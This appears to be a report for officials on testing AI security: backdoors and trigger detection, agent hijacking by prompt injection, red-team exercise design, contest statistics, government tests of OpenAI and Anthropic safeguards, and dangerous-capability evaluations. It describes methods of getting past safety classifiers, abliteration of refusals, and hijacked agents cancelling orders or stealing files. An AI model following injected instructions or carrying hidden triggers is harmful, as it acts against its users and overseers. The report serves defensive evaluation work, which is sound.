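### The kinds of attack

An attacker can change a system's answers by altering only its input. A model that reads scanned forms turns each image into numbers and combines them into a score for each possible reading, so small changes to the image can change which reading scores highest. Attackers who have a copy of the model can calculate which changes help most, while others try many variations and watch the answers. A smuggler might add faint marks to a form so that an officer sees one importer's registration number and the model reads another's. Testers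 set a limit on how much the image may change and report how often changes within that limit alter the model's answer.

An attacker who can reach the training data can poison it by adding or relabelling examples. Sometimes this makes the model worse. A more careful attacker plants a hidden trigger, also called a Trojan or backdoor, and the model works normally until that signal appears. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, gives the example of a road-sign model whose training data include a few stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign".

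Other attackers want to steal something. They may coax a system into revealing private files, break into the computers that store a model's weights, or ask a model many questions and train an imitation on its answers. For example, a smuggler would gain most from stealing a list of the features that make the customs agent suspicious.

Jailbreaks and agent hijacking both work through what the model reads, and people often confuse them. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to break its rules. In agent hijacking, the user is honest and the attacker is whoever wrote the material the agent reads. At the customs agency, a jailbreak would require a corrupt officer, while anyone with an email address could attempt a hijacking. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as fundamentally different problems.

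AI systems are much harder to attack when they have several layers of defence. In September 2025, the security firms HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with 217 participants. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of them completed the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several defences in a row.

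### Hidden triggers

Ordinary testing is very unlikely to reveal a hidden trigger. If somebody had taught the customs agent to ignore any shipment with one unusual reference number, it could still have found 372 of the 400 test shipments, because none of them had that number. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, set up the TrojAI programme to look for a better method. The programme started work in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026.

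The programme concentrated on inspecting finished models, because many organisations get their models from outside and cannot see how they were trained. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, ARM, Peraton Labs, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute built detectors, while NIST and three other laboratories built the test models and scored the results. The testers ran each detector on models that the detector's developers had never seen.

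*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast because it doesn't require running the model, but it works best on small models and when the detector has clean and poisoned examples to learn from. Trigger inversion reconstructs an input that would set off the bad behaviour. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the more successful method as the models grew.

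The results suggest that buyers cannot fully rely on tools that detect or remove triggers planted in AI models. Models that no one has tampered with also pick up shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grass, and these often set off false alarms. Attackers can sometimes exploit an accidental shortcut as they would a planted one. Detectors that worked on images often failed on language until their makers reworked them, and many were tuned too closely to one round of the competition. No team could guarantee that it had removed a trigger completely. Combining detectors from different teams worked better on the test data than combining several from one team, though the advantage was less reliable on models that the testers had held back.

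Large language models are the hardest case. A trigger can be a topic or the course of a conversation as well as a phrase, so there are far too many possibilities to search. Reese and colleagues call this a security crisis. The programme also left out agents and models with more than about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the customs agent is probably outside its scope on both counts. The agency cannot buy a scan that proves its agent's language model has no hidden trigger. It can follow the report's advice to check where models and data came from, filter what reaches the system, watch for odd behaviour and have a red team test the system before use. These measures make a trigger less likely to do damage but cannot rule one out.

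### A red-team exercise, step by step

Hijacking is easier to test directly because the firm can play the smuggler. A sound exercise for the customs agent would have seven steps (all figures are illustrative).

1. Choose the attacker's goal. The directors and the firm need outcomes that they can check, such as "a container of rifles leaves the port with no inspection request on file". They add a dishonest importer who wants officers to open a rival's containers, and a thief who wants the names of importers under suspicion.

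2. Set the rules. The attackers may send email and shipping papers but may not log in to the agency's network. The firm tells them how the agent works, which saves time but makes their task easier than a real smuggler's. They attack a copy of the system that holds invented importers, and a named official can stop the exercise.

3. Fix the number of attempts. The attackers get 100 messages for each of 40 shipments. The firm counts every message, including those that the attackers regard as practice.

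4. Judge the results. A program checks whether the inspection request is missing. The firm also needs a control, because the agent misses about 7% of prohibited shipments without any help from an attacker. The firm therefore runs each shipment several times with honest email first, and keeps only shipments that the agent reliably flags. Whether the agent also concealed the manipulation from the officer is harder to check automatically. Another AI model can make a first judgement, with people settling disputes.

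5. Rate the severity. The firm considers how much harm a successful attack would do and how much knowledge, skill and persistence it takes. An attack that lets rifles through once in 50 tries deserves attention before one that always works but only changes the greeting in a summary.

6. Disclose privately. The firm reports its findings to the agency and the vendor. If the weakness lies in the underlying language model, the vendor tells that model's maker, whose other customers have the same problem. Everyone agrees on how long the vendor has to fix a flaw before the firm may publish, and the published account omits the text of the attack.

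7. Retest. The firm repeats the successful attacks, tries variations and looks for new ones. It also repeats the regression test on the 400 ordinary shipments.

The regression test catches a common problem, a defense that also keeps the agent from doing its work. PromptGuard, a tool that detects hidden instructions, throws out any document it flags, including the information the agent needed. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent protected by PromptGuard finished only about 16% of its real tasks under one attack. At the port, a smuggler could exploit such a filter by making incriminating papers look like an attack, unless the agency sent everything the filter rejected to an officer.

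### Old attacks and new ones

The firm's choice of attacks can change the result completely. CAISI demonstrated this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, which describes tests of agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from ETH Zurich with simulated settings for office work, travel, messaging and banking. In each scenario, an agent had a legitimate task but came across data containing instructions to do something harmful.

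The strongest attack that came with the framework succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red teamers from UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back, so they could not have tailored the attacks to the test tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. The 11% figure measured how well the model resisted familiar attacks. An agency told that a product "blocks 89% of known attacks" should ask when anyone last wrote a new attack for it.

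CAISI also compared five harmful tasks that ranged from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to stealing a user's files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. The average success rate was 57%, but rates varied so much between tasks that the average alone would have been of very little use to a buyer deciding which to fix first. Data theft rarely worked but would be very damaging. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program often worked and could make many other attacks possible.

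### One try or a hundred

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed, so it means little unless you know how many attempts were allowed. When CAISI's testers tried each of five tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

Suppose a message has a 1% chance of hijacking the customs agent each time a smuggler sends it (an illustrative figure). If p is the chance on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

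1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01, the smuggler has about a 10% chance of success after ten tries, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ or about 63% after 100, and 95% after 300. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 tries, the directors need a success rate of about 0.05% per try. The firm would have to make about 6,000 attempts without success to support that claim, by the rule of dividing 3 by the number of error-free trials.

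Real attackers learn from failures and borrow tricks that worked elsewhere, so their tries are not independent and 63% is too low. The smuggler may be able to buy access to the same language model, practise at home, and send the agency only a message that already works.

Other effects make the estimate too high. Some shipments may be impossible to hijack, however often the smuggler tries. If attacks succeed half the time on 2% of shipments and never on the rest, the average is still 1% per try, but a smuggler with one randomly chosen shipment has only about a 2% chance of success, even after 100 tries. Failed messages also leave records, so officers may block the sender or open the container.

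Published figures show how far off the simple sum can be. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Without added safeguards, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 98% by the 20th. Safeguards lowered the figure after 200 attempts to 57.1%, and in a restricted coding setting all 200 attempts failed. The firm should therefore let its attackers keep going and report the share of shipments they have hijacked after one, ten and 100 tries, rather than calculate it from the single-try rate.

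### The Gray Swan contests

Gray Swan's contests have produced the largest public body of evidence of this kind. The firm held its first large contest for AI agents in spring 2025, with UK AISI among the sponsors. The organisers hid the models' names from the players. One agent was a shopping assistant with information that its user was 14, and players had to get it to buy a gun. Automated judges ruled on each entry immediately, and government experts were available to hear appeals, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

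*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which UK AISI and CAISI both worked on, describes a later contest. Players could attack only through material that the agent read, and in nearly every scenario they also had to keep the agent's reply to its user from revealing the hijacking.

| | Spring 2025 contest | Later contest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
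| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Players | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | more than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |

Players hijacked or otherwise broke every model in both contests. The paper on the first contest gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, which differs from the figure in the last row because it is a share of user sessions, and each session seems to have held several attempts. Much of the fourfold gap between 12.7% and the second contest's 3.2% therefore comes from the way of counting rather than from safer agents. Even the two figures in the table are not strictly comparable, since the first contest included attacks by the user and the second required attacks to be concealed. For an agency whose agent reads strangers' email, the most relevant result from the first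 contest is that hidden instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks by the user in 5.7%.

Models differed widely in the later contest. Attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time, and attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 only 0.5%. But players found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, or 35%. That figure would matter more to an attacker than the 0.5% a vendor could truthfully advertise.

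Dziemian and colleagues also reran successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model, while attacks that had beaten one of Alibaba's Qwen models never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A vendor that tests its product only with attacks collected from weak models is therefore giving it an easy test. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that resistance to attack did not consistently follow general ability, so a buyer cannot assume that the most capable model is the safest.

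Players saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to trigger, which a real attacker would have to guess, but each attack had to work in a single turn. The organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most models. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. The bound holds for these players, but better ones might exceed it.

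Gray Swan gives UK AISI and CAISI all the contest data. Each developer receives the attacks on its own model and on models that anyone can download, and the firm withholds the rest so that developers cannot train on the whole test. The contest now recurs with new scenarios and models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. Defences have improved since the first round. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that attacks carried over from the contest succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

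### Government testers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Contest agents work in simulated settings, but in 2025 government testers attacked real products. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of this testing on 12 September.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and attacked it again after its release. It found two software flaws that at first looked useless because of the product's other defences. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack that got past those defences. The combined attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), a skilled attacker could in some circumstances have taken control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within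 one business day.

The testers might never have found the two flaws without knowing conventional software security, and might have dismissed them without knowing language models. The customs agency has the same reason to let one firm attack the agent, the inspection system and the connection between them.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against using its models to make biological weapons. From May 2025 until the launch of GPT-5 in August, its testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. They had a version of the model without some of its guardrails, and could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which described gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out unchecked.

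By the end, developing a universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished. This is the main reason the 63% figure can overstate the danger for a product that monitors its users. It is less reassuring for the customs agency, because a smuggler who practises on a private copy of a model sets off no warnings.

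Anthropic gave both institutes access to its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several ways past early versions, including false claims that a person had already reviewed the material and harmful text split into innocent-looking pieces. The company patched the first weakness. Another attack disguised whole harmful conversations, and Anthropic redesigned the filters because a patch would have stopped that attack but not similar ones. The testers had models with every level of protection, from none to full, and could see the score the filters gave each attempt.

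These are the companies' own accounts. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the collaboration and the depth of access but, like NIST, refers readers to the two companies for details. Both companies admitted to embarrassing flaws, which makes the accounts more believable, but they chose which flaws to describe and had already fixed nearly all of them. Apart from CAISI's 50%, they published no success rates, nor did they report how many attempts the testers made or which weaknesses remained. The accounts are good evidence that expert testers with deep access find serious faults, but weak evidence of how safe the products were afterwards.

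### Contests, hired experts and automated attackers

An agency can pay for attacks in three ways.

| | Prize contest | Hired experts | Automated attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main strength | Many people with different ideas | Can combine flaws across a whole system | Can repeat thousands of attempts after every update |
| Main weakness | Players choose where to spend their effort | Few people and limited hours | Often finds the same trick again and again |
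| Best use for the customs agency | Comparing language models before buying | Attacking the agent together with the port's systems | Searching widely and retesting |

Contests attract many attempts for little money. The prizes in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest came to about ten cents per attempt, not counting the cost of running it. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* profiled a security engineer at a games company who had earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year. But people who play partly for fun can ignore a dull scenario that matters a great deal to a customs agency. The agency also cannot show its targeting rules to thousands of strangers, so it will mostly use contest results that others have paid for.

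Gray Swan's business matters when interpreting those results. Forbes lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its customers, and one of its founders, Zico Kolter, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The firm also uses contest data to train Shade, its automated attacker, and Cygnal, a defensive filter that it sells. In December 2026 it launched a public tracker that includes a hijacking benchmark. Unlike its private work for developers, Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, keeps editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest (Gray Swan, 2026). These are reasonable safeguards, although the companies in the ranking are still its customers.

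Expert testers can assess a system's design as well as try to break it. Testers from FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and found only three partial vulnerabilities. According to VentureBeat, they also warned that the product relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it worked, which could become a single point of failure. CAISI's specialists found a much more serious attack on the same product, so an agency should not rely on a reassuring report from one team.

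Automated attackers have improved fastest. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red by having it attack other models while they learned to resist. In a recreation of the Gray Swan contest, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It cut the price of one item to 50 cents, listed an expensive item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order.

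Google DeepMind's researchers found that the attacker's ability matters as much as the target's. Kurakin and colleagues set 16 AI agents to work together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes on what had nearly worked. When three weaker Gemini models played the attackers, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for the first 150 tries. When it attacked a copy of itself, the copy resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and 66% after the full 320. A test using only the weaker attackers would have given a perfect score to a model that a stronger one could hijack in a third of cases. The researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model, and the attackers' goals were mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, which a model may resist less than an obvious crime. The percentages therefore show the effect of a stronger attacker but do not describe Google's finished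 products.

A test can find many successful attacks and still cover only a few techniques. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities compared two automated tools by retraining a small model on the attacks each had found. One tool had collected 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection was weaker. At worst, new attacks hijacked it in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other version. Help Net Security reports that the researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, since a tool that finds one good trick tends to reword it. Forty tasks is a small test, but the model trained on the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. The customs agency should ask its firm how many different techniques worked, as well as how many messages.

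Developers also train their models against their own automated attackers, which makes scores from those attackers harder to interpret. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on direct attacks from its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and the model now fails on only 0.05% of them. Yet The Decoder reports that about 3.8% of "stronger" hidden instructions still succeed. An outside firm needs attackers that the developer has not trained against.

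To test the customs agent, the firm could first run its automated attacker on all 40 shipments and sort the successful attacks by technique. The firm's experts could then work on the kinds of attack that the automated attacker handles badly, such as a message that passes the email filter, changes the agent's summary and persuades a tired officer to close the file.

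## Testing for dangerous abilities

The security firm has tried to turn the customs agent against the agency that uses it. Government testing centres worry about a wider set of victims. They use capability evaluations to find out how much the language model inside such an agent could help a criminal or a hostile state. These evaluations test how well a model can perform, at its best, on dangerous tasks such as breaking into computer networks or planning the production of a nerve agent.

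The results also matter to the customs directors, because a smuggler who hijacks the agent can use whatever skills its model has. If the model can read invoices and little else, the smuggler can hide a container, but a model that can also exploit software flaws might let the smuggler get from the inspection system into the rest of the port's network.

### Why testers want the safeguards off

CAISI and UK AISI concentrate on cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. A shortage of skilled people has long limited the harm a small group can do in these fields, and a model that supplied the skill would weaken that limit.

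Developers often lend the government versions with reduced safeguards, because officials have to plan for attackers who get past the refusals. Some attackers will find a jailbreak. Others may steal a model's weights or download them, since many good models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights for anyone to run. People who run a model on their own computers can leave out the developer's filters and remove the trained refusals by "abliteration", which finds the pattern of activity behind refusals inside the model and deletes it.

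"Reduced safeguards" can mean turning off system-level safeguards, which are separate programs such as filters that screen questions and answers, or removing model-level safeguards, which are refusals that the developer trained into the model. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the staff tested three American models only with the system-level safeguards off and the model-level ones still active. The scores may therefore be a little low if a model declined parts of a task that it could have done.

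The testers also need people who can recognise a dangerous answer. NIST convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, whose national security experts from several agencies regularly comment on the evaluations.

### From exam questions to simulated networks

Question sets are the cheapest method and the least realistic. GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, includes only those that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. It once separated strong models from weak ones, but in CAISI's July 2026 results, five leading American and Chinese models all scored between 90% and 96%, so the test now does little to show which is more capable. Making a weapon also takes much more than knowing the answers to questions. UK AISI has therefore added tests in which models answer open-ended questions, write laboratory protocols and troubleshoot failed experiments, and it reports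 that models now beat PhD-level experts at all three. Even with a correct protocol, a person still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

Hacking exercises test whether a model can carry out a task, not just describe it. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester hides a piece of text, the "flag", inside a vulnerable program or website, and the model has to break in to read it. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the text or doesn't. CAISI uses 285 difficult challenges of this kind from an Arizona State University platform.

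Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench, which tests AI models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns partial credit through 16 milestones, which range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. The patch shows where the flaw is, but real attackers can also study a published fix and target people who are slow to install it.

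Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, are the closest tests to a real intrusion. "The Last Ones", a UK AISI range, is a simulated corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Completing a long chain of steps is much harder than completing a single challenge. A model that got each step right 95% of the time and could not recover from mistakes would finish the range only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). To finish 60% of the time, it would need to get more than 98% of the steps right. Real agents can retry steps, so they can succeed with lower accuracy, but that requires noticing and fixing their mistakes, which is a separate skill.

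In May 2026 the best result on that range was six successes in ten attempts. The same model also completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in three attempts out of ten. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" three times in ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, since the Wilson interval runs from 31% to 83% for six successes and from 11% to 60% for three. But they are enough to show that both models can complete the range, which is what a government most needs to know.

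The test networks are small, and nobody defends them. An agent can therefore get through without penalty even if its actions would set off alarms at a bank. UK AISI acknowledges that its results do not show how well models would do against defended systems.

### Comparing people with and without the model

A human uplift study measures how much an AI model would help an attacker. Researchers usually run it as a randomised controlled trial, in which some participants are randomly assigned to use the model and the rest use only the resources they would otherwise have had. If the two groups then perform differently, the model is the likely cause. A benchmark cannot measure this help, because a model that can answer questions about growing bacteria adds nothing for someone who could find the same instructions in a library.

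Suppose that 80 volunteers with some laboratory training try to grow a harmless microbe that stands in for a dangerous one (all figures are illustrative). Half have the internet and half have the internet plus the model. Ten of the first 40 succeed and 18 of the second. The uplift is 45% − 25% = 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.104

The 95% interval therefore runs from about zero to 40 points. An official could fairly report either that the study did not prove any uplift or that the model nearly doubled the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, the researchers would need about 85 people in each group, all with the right background and willing to spend days in a laboratory. Such a study is hard to fit into the 30 days that the June executive order allows.

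Trials that compare people working with and without an AI model are hard to run well. Volunteers who have never used the model well will get less out of it than a determined criminal would. The developer may update the model during the trial, and people in the control group may use a different chatbot at home. Researchers must also decide whether the control group gets a search engine or last year's chatbot, which already gives some help. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about problems like these, from study design to the use of results. Emerging remedies include standard task libraries, which would make studies comparable, and versioned infrastructure, which records exactly which model and tools the volunteers had.

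In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) borrow a checklist that social scientists have used for decades. The checklist covers whether a measured difference is larger than chance would produce, whether the model caused it, whether the task measures the ability that matters, and whether the result would hold for other people and places. They add a fifth requirement, that others should be able to see, repeat and verify the work. This is hard to meet in weapons research, where publishing the task might itself be dangerous.

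Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST's January 2026 draft on testing language models dealt with automated benchmarks. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI released a draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027, according to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), so an agency that commissions an uplift study this winter will have to write many of its own rules.

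### Elicitation

Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model's best performance. They write clear instructions and give the model tools, such as a command line. They also decide how long the model may keep trying and choose the scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and feeds the results back.

Poor elicitation can easily make a model look weaker than it is, but rarely makes it look stronger unless the test itself is flawed. The customs agency can accept this error when it measures how many prohibited shipments its agent finds, because a low score only makes the agency cautious. In tests for dangerous abilities, however, a low score is reassuring, and a finding that the model cannot attack a corporate network may only mean that the testers did not try very hard.

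Small choices in how a test is set up make a noticeable difference to scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, the model scored 5% to 10% lower without a prompt from its Chinese developer that only specified the answer format. CAISI also reports that its scores on a popular programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to differences in instructions, scaffold and budget.

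### The study of test budgets

Testers measure the length of an agent's run in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, or in turns, each of which is one action and its result. Nearly all evaluations cap one or the other because computing time costs money. Until late 2025 the cap seldom mattered, since most models strayed from the task long before they reached it.

UK AISI and Irregular tested whether this was still true. Each ran part of its private collection of hacking tasks on models released before November 2025 and on models released that month. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular up to 1,000 turns. Both added software that condensed the record of earlier work so a model could keep going after filling its memory. They published the results in March 2026 as UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

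The newer models benefited more than the older ones from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models could not do these tasks.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If s is the success rate, B the budget and c the gain per doubling, then

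s(B) ≈ s(B₀) + c × log₂(B ÷ B₀)

UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a rise of 25 points over 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the rise were steady, the model would score about 18% with 10 million tokens. If a government had set a hypothetical alarm threshold of 25%, the model would pass when tested with 10 million tokens and fail with 50 million. Many reports do not state the token budget.

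The larger budgets were affordable. UK AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Most of Irregular's cost less than $20, though runs on a few hard challenges cost nearly $100. Testing a model on 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $10,000 at UK AISI's average, which even a small government centre can pay.

Irregular proposes judging budgets by cost per success, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is very high at tiny budgets, where nothing works. It falls as successes appear, then rises again when the extra tokens go to runs that have already made an unrecoverable mistake. UK AISI suggests finding the budget where the figure is lowest, to avoid overspending. That budget is a good guide to what a cost-conscious criminal would do, but a poor guide to the most a model can do. In the example above, if cost rises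 in proportion to tokens and a 50-million-token run costs $10, each success costs $8 at the small budget and $33 at the large one, which an intelligence service trying to get into one particular ministry would willingly pay.

An attacker could instead make many short attempts. Twenty-five runs of 2 million tokens cost the same as one run of 50 million. If each short run had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long run. But if the 5% comes from a few easy tasks that the model always solves, repetition doesn't help. Testers can distinguish these cases only by varying both the length and the number of attempts.

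The two teams acknowledge that the study covered only hacking, that its samples were too small to determine exact success rates, and that they could not separate the models' skill from the quality of the scaffolds.

UK AISI addressed the first limit later that year in a follow-up, *More compute, more capability*. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two sets of software tasks by about 25%. A budget of up to 5 million tokens improved results on difficult academic questions by about 22%. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running its code, and to help little where it gets no feedback.

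The follow-up also explains why success keeps gradually increasing. Across 289 software and hacking tasks, the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a skilled person. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long one took millions, and the researchers estimated that week-long work would take billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest and most worrying tasks first. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens.

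### Assessing Chinese models

CAISI's remit includes assessing the abilities of foreign models and the state of international competition. The Chinese models it has assessed most closely are open-weight, so its staff could download the weights without anyone granting access and run them on servers they controlled. They first reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check that they had set the models up properly.

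CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields. To combine them it used item response theory, which educational testers developed to mark students who sit different exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

This is the same kind of equation as the one for the customs agent's shipments, but with many models instead of one agent. CAISI then converts ability into points, with 400 more points meaning ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points over DeepSeek V4 Pro gives it about 14 times the odds, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

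CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models only two months old. The choice of tests seems to explain much of the difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek's model scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, the scores were 44% and 60%. Public questions can leak into training data, and developers tend to publicise the tests on which they do well. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

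In July CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June, and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. Its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, then four months old. The scores below are percentages from the July assessment.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
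|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on V8) | not available | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 32 (estimated) | 39 | 48 | 71 | 66 |
| PortBench (private) | 44 | 42 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public) | 74 | 75 | 87 | 81 | 90 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90 | 91 | 91 | 96 | 93 |

The Chinese models are close behind on the last two rows and far behind on the first three. An agency that saw only the public test results would underestimate the gap.

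GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. However, it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building real attacks but do not sound malicious. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because anyone who runs it privately can remove the refusals.

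Suppose the customs vendor wants to cut costs by moving the agent to GLM-5.2. The directors would care little about the refusals, since their officers do not ask for malware, and more that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. CAISI's automated attacker, which writes new attacks for each model, had to try longer against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but not as long as against closed American ones. CAISI ran the automated test with only one attacker's goal and one route of attack, so the security firm should repeat it with the customs agency's own papers.

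CAISI's method is open to several objections.

CAISI capped its capture-the-flag runs at 1 million "weighted" tokens, while UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens, but the two units differ. CAISI counts every token a model writes, 23% of the new tokens it reads, and 2% of all the tokens it reads, including new and repeated ones. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens and read 23.5 million, of which 1 million were new, would just reach CAISI's cap, though UK AISI would count nearly 24 million tokens. The cap may therefore be reasonable, but CAISI did not publish scores at several budgets, so readers cannot tell whether scores were still rising at the cap. UK AISI found that newer models generally gain more from extra tokens. If that holds for newer American models, the real gap could be wider than eight months.

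Another limitation is that the equation gives each model a single ability score, so a model that was very good at hacking and poor at mathematics would come out as average. CAISI partly addressed this in its July assessment by fitting a separate scale for hacking. In the May assessment, DeepSeek's only hacking score was an estimate made with the same equation from a subset of the challenges. The July figures are therefore more useful to an official concerned mainly with cyberattacks.

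Outsiders also cannot check PortBench, the test that shows the gap most clearly, because CAISI keeps it private so that nobody can train on it. CAISI has promised a detailed description. The results apply only to the versions CAISI ran, and the developers' own online services may behave differently.

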